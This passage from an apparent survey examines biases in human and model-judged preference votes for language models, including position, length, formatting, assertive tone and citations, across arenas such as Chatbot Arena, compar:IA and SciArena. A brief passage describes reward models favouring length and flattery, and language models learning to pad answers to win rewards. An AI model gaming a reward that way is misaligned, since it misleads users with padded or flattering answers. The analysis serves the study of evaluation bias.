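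A click further down the list is more informative, because the user has usually seen the results above it and passed them over. In the first phase of the study, before any manipulation, the researchers counted only preferences for a clicked result over a skipped one above it. Of these, 81% agreed with the judges' rankings, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that a system that learns only from such preferences tends to reverse its own ranking, because the preferences always contradict the displayed order. Copilot Arena's random order would prevent this, but keeping only the votes for the lower suggestion would discard about six votes in seven.

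Their alternative keeps every click and reweights it. They assume the chance of a click is the chance that the user sees that position in the list, multiplied by the chance that a user who sees the result wants it. Dividing each click by the chance of being seen corrects for position, so a click at a position only 10% of users see counts ten times. The researchers estimated the chances of being seen on a live search engine for scientific articles. For a week, they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21, and compared how often users clicked on the same result in each position.

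In a live test, the ranking trained on reweighted clicks beat one trained on raw clicks on 95 queries and lost on 60, with 102 ties. In simulations, collecting more raw clicks barely helped, because the bias towards top results does not average out.

Reweighting works only if position affects choices solely by changing what people see. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) proves that reweighting cannot correct for trust in the ranking, which leads users to click on poor results they have seen. The paper's method subtracts these extra clicks before rescaling. Suppose every user sees the top result and clicks on it 90% of the time when it is relevant and 30% of the time when it is irrelevant. A click rate of c then implies that the result is relevant with probability (c − 0.3)/0.6.

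The right correction for Copilot Arena therefore depends on why people press Tab. If they never looked at the lower suggestion, its few votes should count for more. If they read both suggestions and pressed Tab because it was easier, the correction should subtract some of the upper suggestion's votes.

Either correction needs data in which the order varied. Many commercial systems add a score for content to a score for position, just as the Bradley–Terry formula adds δ to the quality gap. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) discusses when the two scores can be separated, and cites earlier work showing that a standard family of click models needs random swaps between positions. Without swaps, one score can rise and the other fall by the same amount without changing the model's predictions. Suppose one system's suggestions always had the Tab slot, with a shift of 1.5, and were worse than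 their rivals by 0.5. They would win 73% of the votes, the same share as if they were better by 1.0 and had no help from their position, and the log could not be used to distinguish the two cases.

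## Length and formatting in public arena votes

An arena can randomise an answer's position but not its length or formatting, which the model produces as it writes. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the effects of length and formatting from the votes. In most arenas, longer and more heavily formatted answers win more often. A typical difference in length is associated with a log-odds shift of 0.1 to 0.3, which is similar to or somewhat larger than the effect of position among paid annotators and far smaller than the effect of position in Copilot Arena. Researchers disagree about whether this preference is a bias or a fair judgement of the answers.

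### How style control works

Chatbot Arena introduced style control in August 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, explains the method.

The group counted the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), headers, bold phrases and lists in each answer. For each vote, it converted the two answers' counts of each feature, A and B, into a relative difference, (A − B)/(A + B). A gap of 20 tokens is 0.02 on this measure for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The group then rescaled each feature's differences so that one unit equals their standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary across votes.

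These differences enter the Bradley–Terry formula as the Δf terms, each with its weight γ_f, and one strength β per model replaces the score r for each answer. A single fit to all the votes estimates the β and γ values together. The adjusted ranking uses only the β values, so it estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

The formula can distinguish a strong model from a wordy one because each model's answers vary in length. Suppose X beats Y 60% of the time overall, but 66% when X's answer is longer than usual for X and 54% when it is shorter. The same two models are compared in both cases, so the fit attributes the 12-point difference to length. It then applies the same γ to the gap between the two models' average lengths. This step is an assumption, since voters may value an extra paragraph more from a terse model than from one that already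 covers everything.

LMSYS estimated a length coefficient (γ) of 0.249. If two models are otherwise evenly matched, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56% of the time. A model whose answers were always that much longer would gain about 43 points on the usual rating scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

Formatting seemed to matter much less than length, with coefficients of 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, these rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056. When it left out the formatting features instead, the length coefficient rose only slightly, to 0.267. Length could therefore explain most of the apparent effect of formatting, while formatting could explain little of the effect of length.

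With all four features in the formula, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Arena later added emoji and tone, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. In the resulting ranking, expressive models such as Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose. In raw win rates, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors asked for insults with prompts such as "Roast me". A rude answer suits that prompt, so the win rate for a tone partly reflects what people asked for.

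Arena, formerly LMArena, still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and it has released the code so that anyone can rerun the calculation. LMArena (2025) found that the style coefficients were fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has defaulted to the unadjusted version since August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that the adjusted version was the default elsewhere, and a third-party tracker, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, still listed it as the default view for text in late October 2026.

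Arena now uses the same technique for influences other than style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the formula for each of these preferences.

### The French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues applied a broader version of style control to compar:IA, using 137,293 French-language votes that chose a winner. In 11.2% of these cases, the conversation continued after the vote, so measuring the whole conversation would count text the voter had not yet seen. The researchers rebuilt each response as it stood at the moment of the vote, leaving out later turns and hidden reasoning. They kept the 116 models with at least 100 votes.

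Besides length and formatting, they measured readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety. For variety, they moved a 50-token window through the answer and averaged the share of distinct words inside it, so a long answer does not score lower just because it has more room to repeat words.

Each result is the change in an answer's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. An 11% increase multiplies the odds by 1.11, a log-odds shift of 0.10, and raises the chance of winning against an evenly matched rival from 50% to 52.6%.

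| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too | Log-odds shift in the last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% | 0.10 |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% | 0.07 |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% | 0.02 |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% | 0.03 |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% | 0.02 |
| Length | | | +8.3% | 0.08 |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% | 0.16 |

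The last model uses the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available and limits the influence of extreme cases. On those same votes, the estimate for bold falls from +20.4% with formatting alone to +11.0% with everything included.

The estimates shrink because the features tend to occur together. Suppose voters care only about length, with a shift of 0.20 per standard deviation, and the difference in bold has a correlation of 0.5 with the difference in length. A formula that includes only bold will give it a coefficient of about 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, even though bold does nothing. Once length enters the formula, the coefficient for bold drops to zero. For small effects, the general rule is roughly

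estimate for bold alone ≈ γ_bold + ρ·γ_length

where ρ is the correlation. Headers, lists and any other feature that accompanies bold add similar terms, so the +27.0% contains part of the effect of each.

A related problem is that the +8.3% for length probably understates how much more often longer answers win. The last model also includes the ratio of different words to total words in the answer. This ratio falls as an answer gets longer, because words repeat, and an answer whose ratio is one standard deviation higher has 26.3% lower odds of winning. The model therefore attributes part of the advantage of long answers to their lower ratio instead of their length. If an answer one standard deviation longer had a ratio half a standard deviation lower, its total log-odds shift would be about 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23.

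Length also matters much more when answers are short. Among answers below the median length, a standard deviation of extra length goes with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among those above it. LMSYS's relative length difference captures some of this pattern because 20 extra tokens count as a large change to a short answer but a trivial one to a long answer. Zilinskas and colleagues used the absolute difference in tokens, so their coefficient is not directly comparable with LMSYS's.

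Many of the raw associations come from differences between models. Models that win often also tend to use more bold and more varied words. Including a term for each model's strength lowers the figure for bold from +29.1% to +11.0% and for vocabulary variety from +32.3% to +16.8%.

Adding length and language to the formula with model strengths and formatting raised the share of votes it classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Even this gain was measured on the same votes that the researchers used to fit the formula. But a log-odds shift of 0.1 can be real and still rarely change the predicted winner, because it does so only when the two models are almost tied. The comparison also leaves out the contribution of formatting, which both versions include.

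The rankings changed far more. With the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten or more places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Many models have similar ratings, so a small change in rating can move a model past dozens of others. compar:IA's live site applies its own style control by default, which in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

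Zilinskas and colleagues found that the adjusted rankings generally agreed less than the raw ranking with benchmarks that do not depend on votes. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they used, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. These results do not support treating the changes in ranking as corrections, though they may look like corrections to people who already think GPT-5.3 is the better model.

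None of the seven differences for formatting is statistically clear. On the Epoch index, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.05. The 38 models also don't include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so the comparison doesn't cover the most striking changes. Still, if formatting had only distorted the votes, removing it should have brought the ranking closer to measured ability, and there is no sign that it did.

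### Why arenas disagree about length

Analyses of three other arenas report length coefficients from similar formulas. The coefficient is 0.27 for Vision Arena, where visitors ask about images; 0.33 for Search Arena, where models can search the web; and 0.141 for SciArena, where researchers compare answers to scientific questions.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reached a different result for SciArena. In 12,249 of its comparisons, an answer one standard deviation longer was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, with a margin of error that runs from −3.4 to +1.0. In ResearchQA, a set of 169 comparisons by annotators at PhD level, it was 21.4 points more likely to win. On the common scale, with the last two conversions approximate, the figures are:

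| Data | Log-odds shift per standard deviation of length | Longer answer's chance in a tied pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| Vision Arena | 0.27 | 57% |
| Search Arena | 0.33 | 58% |
| compar:IA, full model | 0.08 | 52% |
| SciArena, earlier analysis | 0.14 | 54% |
| SciArena, Hou and colleagues | −0.05 | 49% |
| ResearchQA, Hou and colleagues | 0.9 | 71% |

Some of the variation may arise because the coefficients are measured per standard deviation of the difference in length, which can vary between arenas. The same habit among voters can therefore produce different coefficients. Suppose each unit of relative difference in length adds 0.5 to the log-odds in every arena. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.5 in one arena and 0.28 in another, the coefficients will be 0.25 and 0.14. SciArena gives both models the same retrieved papers to write from, which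 may keep their answers closer in length.

The two SciArena results are harder to reconcile this way, because they describe the same arena. A coefficient of 0.141 would raise the longer answer's chance of winning by about 3.5 points, which is outside the range that Hou and colleagues found. They measured length in characters instead of tokens, but the other terms in their formula are a more likely explanation. One term measures how much of an answer's content has no counterpart in the rival answer, using a program that compares the meaning of texts. An increase of one standard deviation in this unique content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points. Longer answers usually have more unique content, so if a formula omits content, the effect of content will appear as an effect of length.

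The formula also includes the number of citations, which probably has the opposite effect on the length coefficient. Annotators preferred answers with fewer citations. If longer answers have more citations, omitting citations from the formula makes length look less attractive than it is, and including them should raise the length coefficient. Hou and colleagues also let the effect of length vary between pairs of models and between subjects, which makes the estimate of the average effect less certain.

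The ResearchQA sample is small, but chance alone cannot explain the difference, since even the low end of the margin of error is 13.9 points. A more serious problem is that all 169 comparisons involve the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the formula has no term for which model wrote which answer. If one model usually writes more and also wins for other reasons, the estimated effect of length will include those other reasons. On compar:IA, the estimated effect of bold more than doubled when the researchers left out the model terms. Adding a term that marks Gemini's answers would show how much of the 21.4 points is due to length, provided Gemini's answer is not always the longer one. Hou and colleagues themselves point to differences in the annotators, the way each project collected its data, and the responses.

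Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) provides some evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash writes long answers. Showdown is an arena inside a chat product, and its ranking also adjusts for style. Before any adjustment, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Assuming the left and right sides behave alike, the longer answer won about 77% of votes that were not ties, a log-odds of 1.2. But 2,000 tokens is almost three times the length of the median answer on compar:IA, and the raw figure includes any advantage of the models that write long answers.

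On SciArena, three of the four AI judges that Hou and colleagues tested were 9 to 11 percentage points more likely to choose an answer if it was one standard deviation longer. The human annotators showed no clear preference on length, and neither did the fourth model, which was trained specifically to judge responses. Telling the models to ignore length left at least 97% of their verdicts unchanged.

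### Bias or fair judgement

People who regard these preferences as a bias can point to cases where presentation seems to outweigh accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Voters who cannot easily check the facts may well judge an answer by how complete and polished it looks.

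The other side replies that completeness and clear structure are part of what makes an answer good. A 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, cited by Zilinskas and colleagues, covered 103 studies with 12,201 participants. It found that signals such as headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply what they learned, and reduced the mental effort they reported. Those studies used teaching materials, not competing chatbot answers, but someone reading a long answer also needs to find the important parts.

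LMSYS gives an example of how adjusting for length can go wrong. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to get it right. Style control then attributes part of the reasoning's benefit to length and removes it from the model's rating.

More votes would not show whether voters reward length itself or a quality that correlates with it. Suppose voters in one arena ignore length and reward completeness, which has a correlation of 0.5 with length, and each standard deviation of completeness raises a response's log-odds of winning by 0.5. In a second arena, voters ignore completeness, and each standard deviation of length raises the log-odds by 0.25. If nobody measures completeness, style control will estimate a length coefficient of about 0.25 in both arenas. The adjustment removes a bias in the second arena, but in the first it takes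 away credit that complete answers deserved.

The difference also matters for training. Padding an answer with empty sentences would win votes only in the second arena. But length predicts votes in the first arena too, so a reward model that is bad at recognising completeness could learn to score length instead. The language model would then learn to pad its answers, even though voters in that arena don't prefer padding.

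In the SciArena reanalysis, the preference for length disappeared once a measure of unique content was included. This suggests that the researchers who voted valued what the longer answers said, though the measure does not show whether the additional material was correct. On compar:IA, code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds for coding requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing tasks, which would fit voters caring whether formatting suits the task. However, the analysts sorted requests into tasks with a simple keyword rule, and they treat these figures as exploratory.

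In the full model, bold was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds after a longer conversation. Bold may impress people who have little else to judge by, or it may help most when they first have to find their way through an answer. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since people chose whether to continue.

Deciding which features belong to style takes judgment, and LMSYS says that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Scale AI also adjusts for loading time, because Showdown's voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a longer wait with more careful thought. Models that reason for longer may also give better answers to hard questions, in which case the adjustment also removes some of the credit for those better answers.

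Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend that arenas publish both rankings, and that they randomly add or remove formatting while keeping the wording the same. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. An arena could test formatting by showing some voters the plain text of an answer and others the version with headings and bold. If bold mainly helps people navigate an answer, removing it should change more votes in a first exchange than in a long conversation. Length is harder to test, because shortening an answer requires deciding which words are unnecessary.

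## Experiments that change tone or layout and keep the question fixed

If two versions of an answer differ only in layout and people choose one more often, the layout must be the reason. Few experiments of this kind use human raters, and most are small. In the most informative one, people strongly preferred answers rewritten as lists and disliked extra length and jargon. Other experiments found that people report fewer errors in confidently worded text, but did not measure how confidence changes a choice between two answers.

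### What makes an edit clean

On compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between how much formatting a model uses and its raw rating, but votes alone can't show whether formatting leads people to vote for a model or better models use more formatting. When an experimenter adds the formatting, model quality no longer determines which answer has it.

An edit is clean if it changes one feature and leaves everything else alone, especially the claims the answer makes. Both versions then have the same quality score r, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula:

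P(edited version chosen) = σ(γ·Δf)

The log-odds of choosing the edited version therefore equal the shift, γ·Δf, so if raters choose that version 60% of the time, the shift is 0.41. If the edit also changes the content by an amount c, the log-odds equal γ·Δf + c.

Texts by different writers usually differ in content as well as style, even on the same topic. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) showed 99 readers pairs of articles about the same false claim, one by a professional fact-checker and one by a language model. The researchers matched the lengths and shuffled the order. About 62% preferred the model's articles, and readers praised their structure and neutral tone. But the articles also differed in the evidence they presented, so the preference may not be due to style.

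Most researchers use a language model to make the edits, which causes side effects. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that a model told to change only the sentiment of a text also tended to correct its typos. They therefore rewrite each text twice. To test jargon, for example, a researcher has the model add jargon to an answer and then remove it from the result, and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. If rewriting adds e to the score each time, the difference is (r + γ·Δf + e) − (r + e) = γ·Δf. This works only if the side effects are the same in both directions. If adding jargon makes an answer longer and removing it makes the answer shorter, the two rewrites still differ in length.

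Showing people two answers that differ only in tone or layout is somewhat artificial, because seeing them side by side draws attention to the difference. Researchers could instead show one version, chosen at random, against an unrelated answer. This is closer to ordinary annotation, but it requires at least four times as many votes to measure the shift with the same precision.

### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

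Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to change the tone of answers from five models. The instructions told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. A baseline condition had no such instruction. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

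One group of crowd workers marked errors in the answers, a second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Together they produced 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers, including quality checks. The instructions could also change how many errors the answers actually contained, so the researchers acted as experts and checked 300 answers for each type of error.

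| Instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to the crowd | According to the experts | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less assertive | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 |
| More assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 |

The crowd marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the experts found the most. The same happened with misrepresentations of information in the prompt, which the crowd marked in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the experts marked them in 14.6% and 19.3%. Complexity had little effect on the crowd, who found factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones.

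The expert figures are less certain than they look. The experts found 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors, so assertive answers may not have contained more errors. But the crowd marked fewer errors in assertive answers, which would be right only if those answers contained fewer, and the experts found no sign of that. The gap between crowd and experts widened from 5 points on cautious answers to 22 on assertive ones, a change of a little over two standard errors. The experts also knew the hypothesis and could presumably tell which answers were assertive.

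A bigger problem is that the instructions changed more than the tone. The instruction to be less assertive raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Some of the remaining answers also had different content. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe under the baseline condition, but its cautious answer described how to make ordinary gin. Hosking and colleagues note that cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

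The main results exclude refusals, which may have made the comparison less fair. If models instructed to be cautious mostly refused the hard questions, the remaining cautious answers covered easier questions than the assertive ones. That alone could explain why the experts found fewer errors in cautious answers. The conclusions were similar with refusals included, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a refusal makes few claims that could be false. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that a model answered under every instruction.

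The study also can't show how much assertiveness changes a preference label. Annotators saw two answers at a time but rated each one separately. More assertive answers had higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, but that may be because good answers sound more assertive. Missed errors probably explain little of this correlation, because in the paper's analysis of another 900 answers, factual errors lowered the quality rating much less than refusals did.

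Annotators' general impression of an answer may explain some of the missed errors. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different prompt. Annotators marked more factual errors in these answers, even though the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad impression may have led them to mark errors that weren't there, and a good impression could similarly lead them to overlook real ones.

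### Changing only the words of certainty

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, ran a much cleaner test of tone. Each of 800 people saw an image, a short scenario and a model's explanation of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers assigned the tone at random and varied it only through expressions of certainty, such as "might" or "without doubt". They also planted errors in many explanations by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

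People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Going from hedged to confident lowered the log-odds of reporting an error by 0.40. In the crowd's figures from Hosking and colleagues, the equivalent drop is 1.2. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the smaller effect here is consistent with some of the earlier effect coming from changes in content.

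These percentages almost certainly include explanations without planted errors, because people reported errors in 39% to 69% of the flawed explanations, depending on error type, and in only 15.5% of the clean ones. Part of the drop may therefore be a harmless decline in false alarms. However, the effect was largest for explanations with a missing step, so confident wording probably caused people to miss some real errors.

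Tone hardly affected how much people agreed with the model's judgement or trusted it. Average agreement was 3.70 out of 7 with hedged wording and 3.78 with confident wording. Confident wording may therefore make annotators less careful without making them like an answer more. But each person saw only one explanation, and tone might matter more if people saw a hedged and a confident answer side by side.

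In an earlier experiment, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The shortest version just said something like "I am sure that the answer is [A]", so changing "sure" to "not sure" changed little besides the stated certainty. In the longer versions, the model wrote a new explanation for each level of certainty and sometimes added reasons for doubt, so the content changed too.

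People judged answers more likely to be correct when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. But when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. An annotator who ignored certainty would therefore lose useful information, at least with models whose wording reflects how likely they are to be right.

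### Length against errors

In 2023, Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, then checked and edited them. The answers were either correct or had deliberate factual, spelling or grammatical errors, and were about 50 or 100 words long. Together, 377 crowd workers judged every pair of answers to each question in both orders, for 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts in English, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of these comparisons. They were not necessarily experts in the subject of the questions.

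The paper reports ratings, which convert into expected scores for each matchup, with a tie counted as half a win:

| Matchup | Expected score with the crowd | Expected score with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words, against correct, 50 words | 67% | 68% |
| Correct against grammatical mistakes, both 100 words | 61% | 58% |
| Correct against several major factual errors, both 100 words | 59% | 83% |
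| Several major factual errors, 100 words, against correct, 50 words | 58% | 31% |

For the crowd, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 0.70 on the log-odds scale, while several major errors lowered it by only 0.38. For the experts, the reductions were 0.77 and 1.55. The two groups therefore gave length about the same weight and differed mainly in how much they penalised false claims. Some of the errors were obvious, such as an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute playing.

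With about 33 expert comparisons for each kind of answer, chance could explain why the experts favoured the short correct answer in the last row, but it is unlikely to explain why they penalised major errors at equal length. The crowd's results are more precise, but they don't show that people care more about grammar than accuracy, because the crowd rated answers with major factual errors (1025) almost the same as answers with grammatical mistakes (1015).

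The crowd seems to have missed many errors. In a follow-up, Wu and Aji asked the crowd to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. For accuracy, the crowd rated short answers with several major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963.

The length comparison did not separate length from content, because a 100-word answer usually covers more than a 50-word answer, and Wu and Aji note that the judging criteria included the level of detail.

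### Extra length, jargon and lists

A later experiment found that people often dislike length when it adds little. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the double-rewriting method from *RATE* to make pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. Paid online workers who had passed a test for AI tasks judged every feature except vagueness, which the authors judged themselves.

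| Edit | Pairs in which the human majority preferred the edited version | Implied log-odds shift for one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| More structure, such as lists | about 90% | 1.4 |
| More flattery | about 50% | 0 |
| More length | 33.7% | −0.4 |
| More jargon | 20.9% | −0.9 |

The last column corrects for the majority vote, which exaggerates individual preferences. If each annotator chooses the edited version with probability p, the majority of three chooses it with probability p²(3 − 2p). When p is 80%, for example, the majority chooses the edited version in about 90% of pairs. The correction assumes that p is the same for every pair and that nobody declares a tie, so the shifts are approximate.

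Simply making an answer longer seems to lose votes, which suggests that long answers do well in arenas at least partly because of what they contain. But the edit changed more than length. In the paper's example, the longer version of a simple sentence about exercise also has stiffer language, including "muscular fortification", and extra details about jogging and cortisol. Some people may have objected to the language more than the length.

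The association between jargon and winning answers can be misleading. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train several reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. In the experiment, answers with added jargon won only 20.9% of the time. Technical terms may often appear in knowledgeable answers, which win for other reasons, while needless ones make an answer worse. The two datasets also contained different questions, which may explain part of the reversal.

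For lists, both kinds of evidence favor the structured answer, which won 65.5% of the relevant pairs in the training data and about 90% in the experiment. The researchers suggest that a feature may be more noticeable when it is the main difference between two answers. In the appendix, the instruction printed for removing structure is the one for removing flattery, which is probably a copying mistake. If the researchers used that instruction, the comparison would not properly test structure.

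*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a much weaker human preference for formatting. Two annotators judged 30 pairs and chose the version with Markdown formatting (headings, bold and lists) 57% of the time, a log-odds shift of 0.28. The result is also compatible with no preference, and with only two annotators, one person's taste determines half of it.

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Chen and colleagues, compared how human and model judges responded to rich formatting and fake references. Rich formatting can leave an answer's content unchanged if the words stay the same, but a fake reference adds the false claim that a source supports the answer. Someone who prefers the answer with the reference may therefore be reacting sensibly to false information rather than to the presentation.

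Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 randomly change presentation and use human raters, and many of those include only a few people as a check on model judges. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three graduate students compared 250 pairs in which the researchers had added standard markers but left the body of the answer identical. Ratings of the edited answers stayed within 0.30 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. That rules out a large average effect but not a small one, such as the 0.2-point shift that would result if one rating in five were a point higher.

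The largest recent test with a clean pairwise design used literary passages. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. One was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other was by GPT-4. The passages stayed the same, but some participants saw the correct authorship labels and others saw them reversed. The labels shifted choices by 13.7 percentage points towards the passage labelled as human. Near an even split, that is a log-odds shift of about 0.55.

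### Model judges on the same edits

Model judges often react more strongly to these edits than people do, and sometimes in the opposite direction. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for the human majority. The models preferred the version with added jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. Their preference on structure matched the human one. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the more flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

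In *Judging the Judges*, four of the five models chose Markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the two annotators did. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as the annotators did. There may be a similar gap between models and people for speech. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), model judges consistently preferred clips with richer content when the question was about naturalness and sound quality, while 15 human listeners showed almost no preference.

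Even in 2023, models were better judges than the crowd in some respects. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 penalised major factual errors far more than the crowd did. It rated long answers with such errors at 861 and short correct answers at 1096. But it rated long answers with several minor errors at 1206, above the short correct ones, and long answers with grammatical mistakes at only 771.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adapted the method of Chen and colleagues to test model judges with fake references (invented books, websites and quotations from famous people). The results are evidence about automated labels and don't show whether fake references shift human labels.

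Developers can use extra training to bring reward models partly into line with human judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues created training pairs in which the losing answer was longer, vaguer or fuller of jargon. After training on all three kinds, the reward models scored the answer with added jargon higher in just over 23% of pairs, close to the human rate of 20.9%. They still scored the longer answer higher in 45.2% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for humans, so a language model trained against them could still be rewarded more for added length than it would be by human judges.

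## Citations and rationales attached to the answers

A citation or an argument beside an answer gives the annotator a reason, good or bad, to believe it. Members of the public tend to vote for answers with more citations, including irrelevant ones, but researchers judging scientific answers do not. Rationales can shift judgements much more. In one fact-checking experiment, an explanation moved readers towards its conclusion by about 1.0 on the log-odds scale, whether or not the conclusion was right. However, most experiments on rationales measured people's judgements of what was true, and very few measured which of two responses they preferred.

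### Citations and public votes

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena's web-search section cast over seven weeks in spring 2025. They added the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS had added length. The coefficient was 0.209, so an answer with one standard deviation more citations than an otherwise equal rival would win 55% of the time.

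Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the citations backed up the text. A language model split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the web page cited for it, and classified the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Because this was expensive, they did it for only about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, with no clear effect for contradicting ones. They conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

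The sample of 800 votes is too small to establish that supporting citations are no more strongly associated with winning than irrelevant ones. Each coefficient has a standard error of at least 0.07, so the true coefficient for supporting citations could be 0.2 higher than the one for irrelevant citations. The finding that irrelevant citations are associated with winning is more secure, since their coefficient of 0.27 is well above zero.

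Voters in Search Arena may not have been reacting to the citations themselves. Each model ran its own search, and models that read more pages also cited more. The version of sonar-pro that read more search results won 63.9% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the version that read fewer. The formula includes a term for each model's strength, which accounts for such differences on average, but a single model may research some questions more thoroughly than others. Some "irrelevant" citations also came close to supporting the claim, for example when a model drew an inference that went slightly beyond its source.

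With the number of citations held fixed, voters also tended to favor answers that cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow (coefficient 0.073) and to disfavor those that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). After reading some of the losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for questions about current events.

### Citations and expert votes

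*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes votes from 102 researchers, each of whom had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour of training before voting. Both models in a comparison wrote from the same papers, so neither could win by searching better.

Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones had a coefficient of −0.154. The number of citations hardly mattered, at 0.039. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with Search Arena and conclude that their own voters care whether a citation fits the claim. They are probably right, but because they put irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category, its coefficient could be negative even if voters penalized only contradictions.

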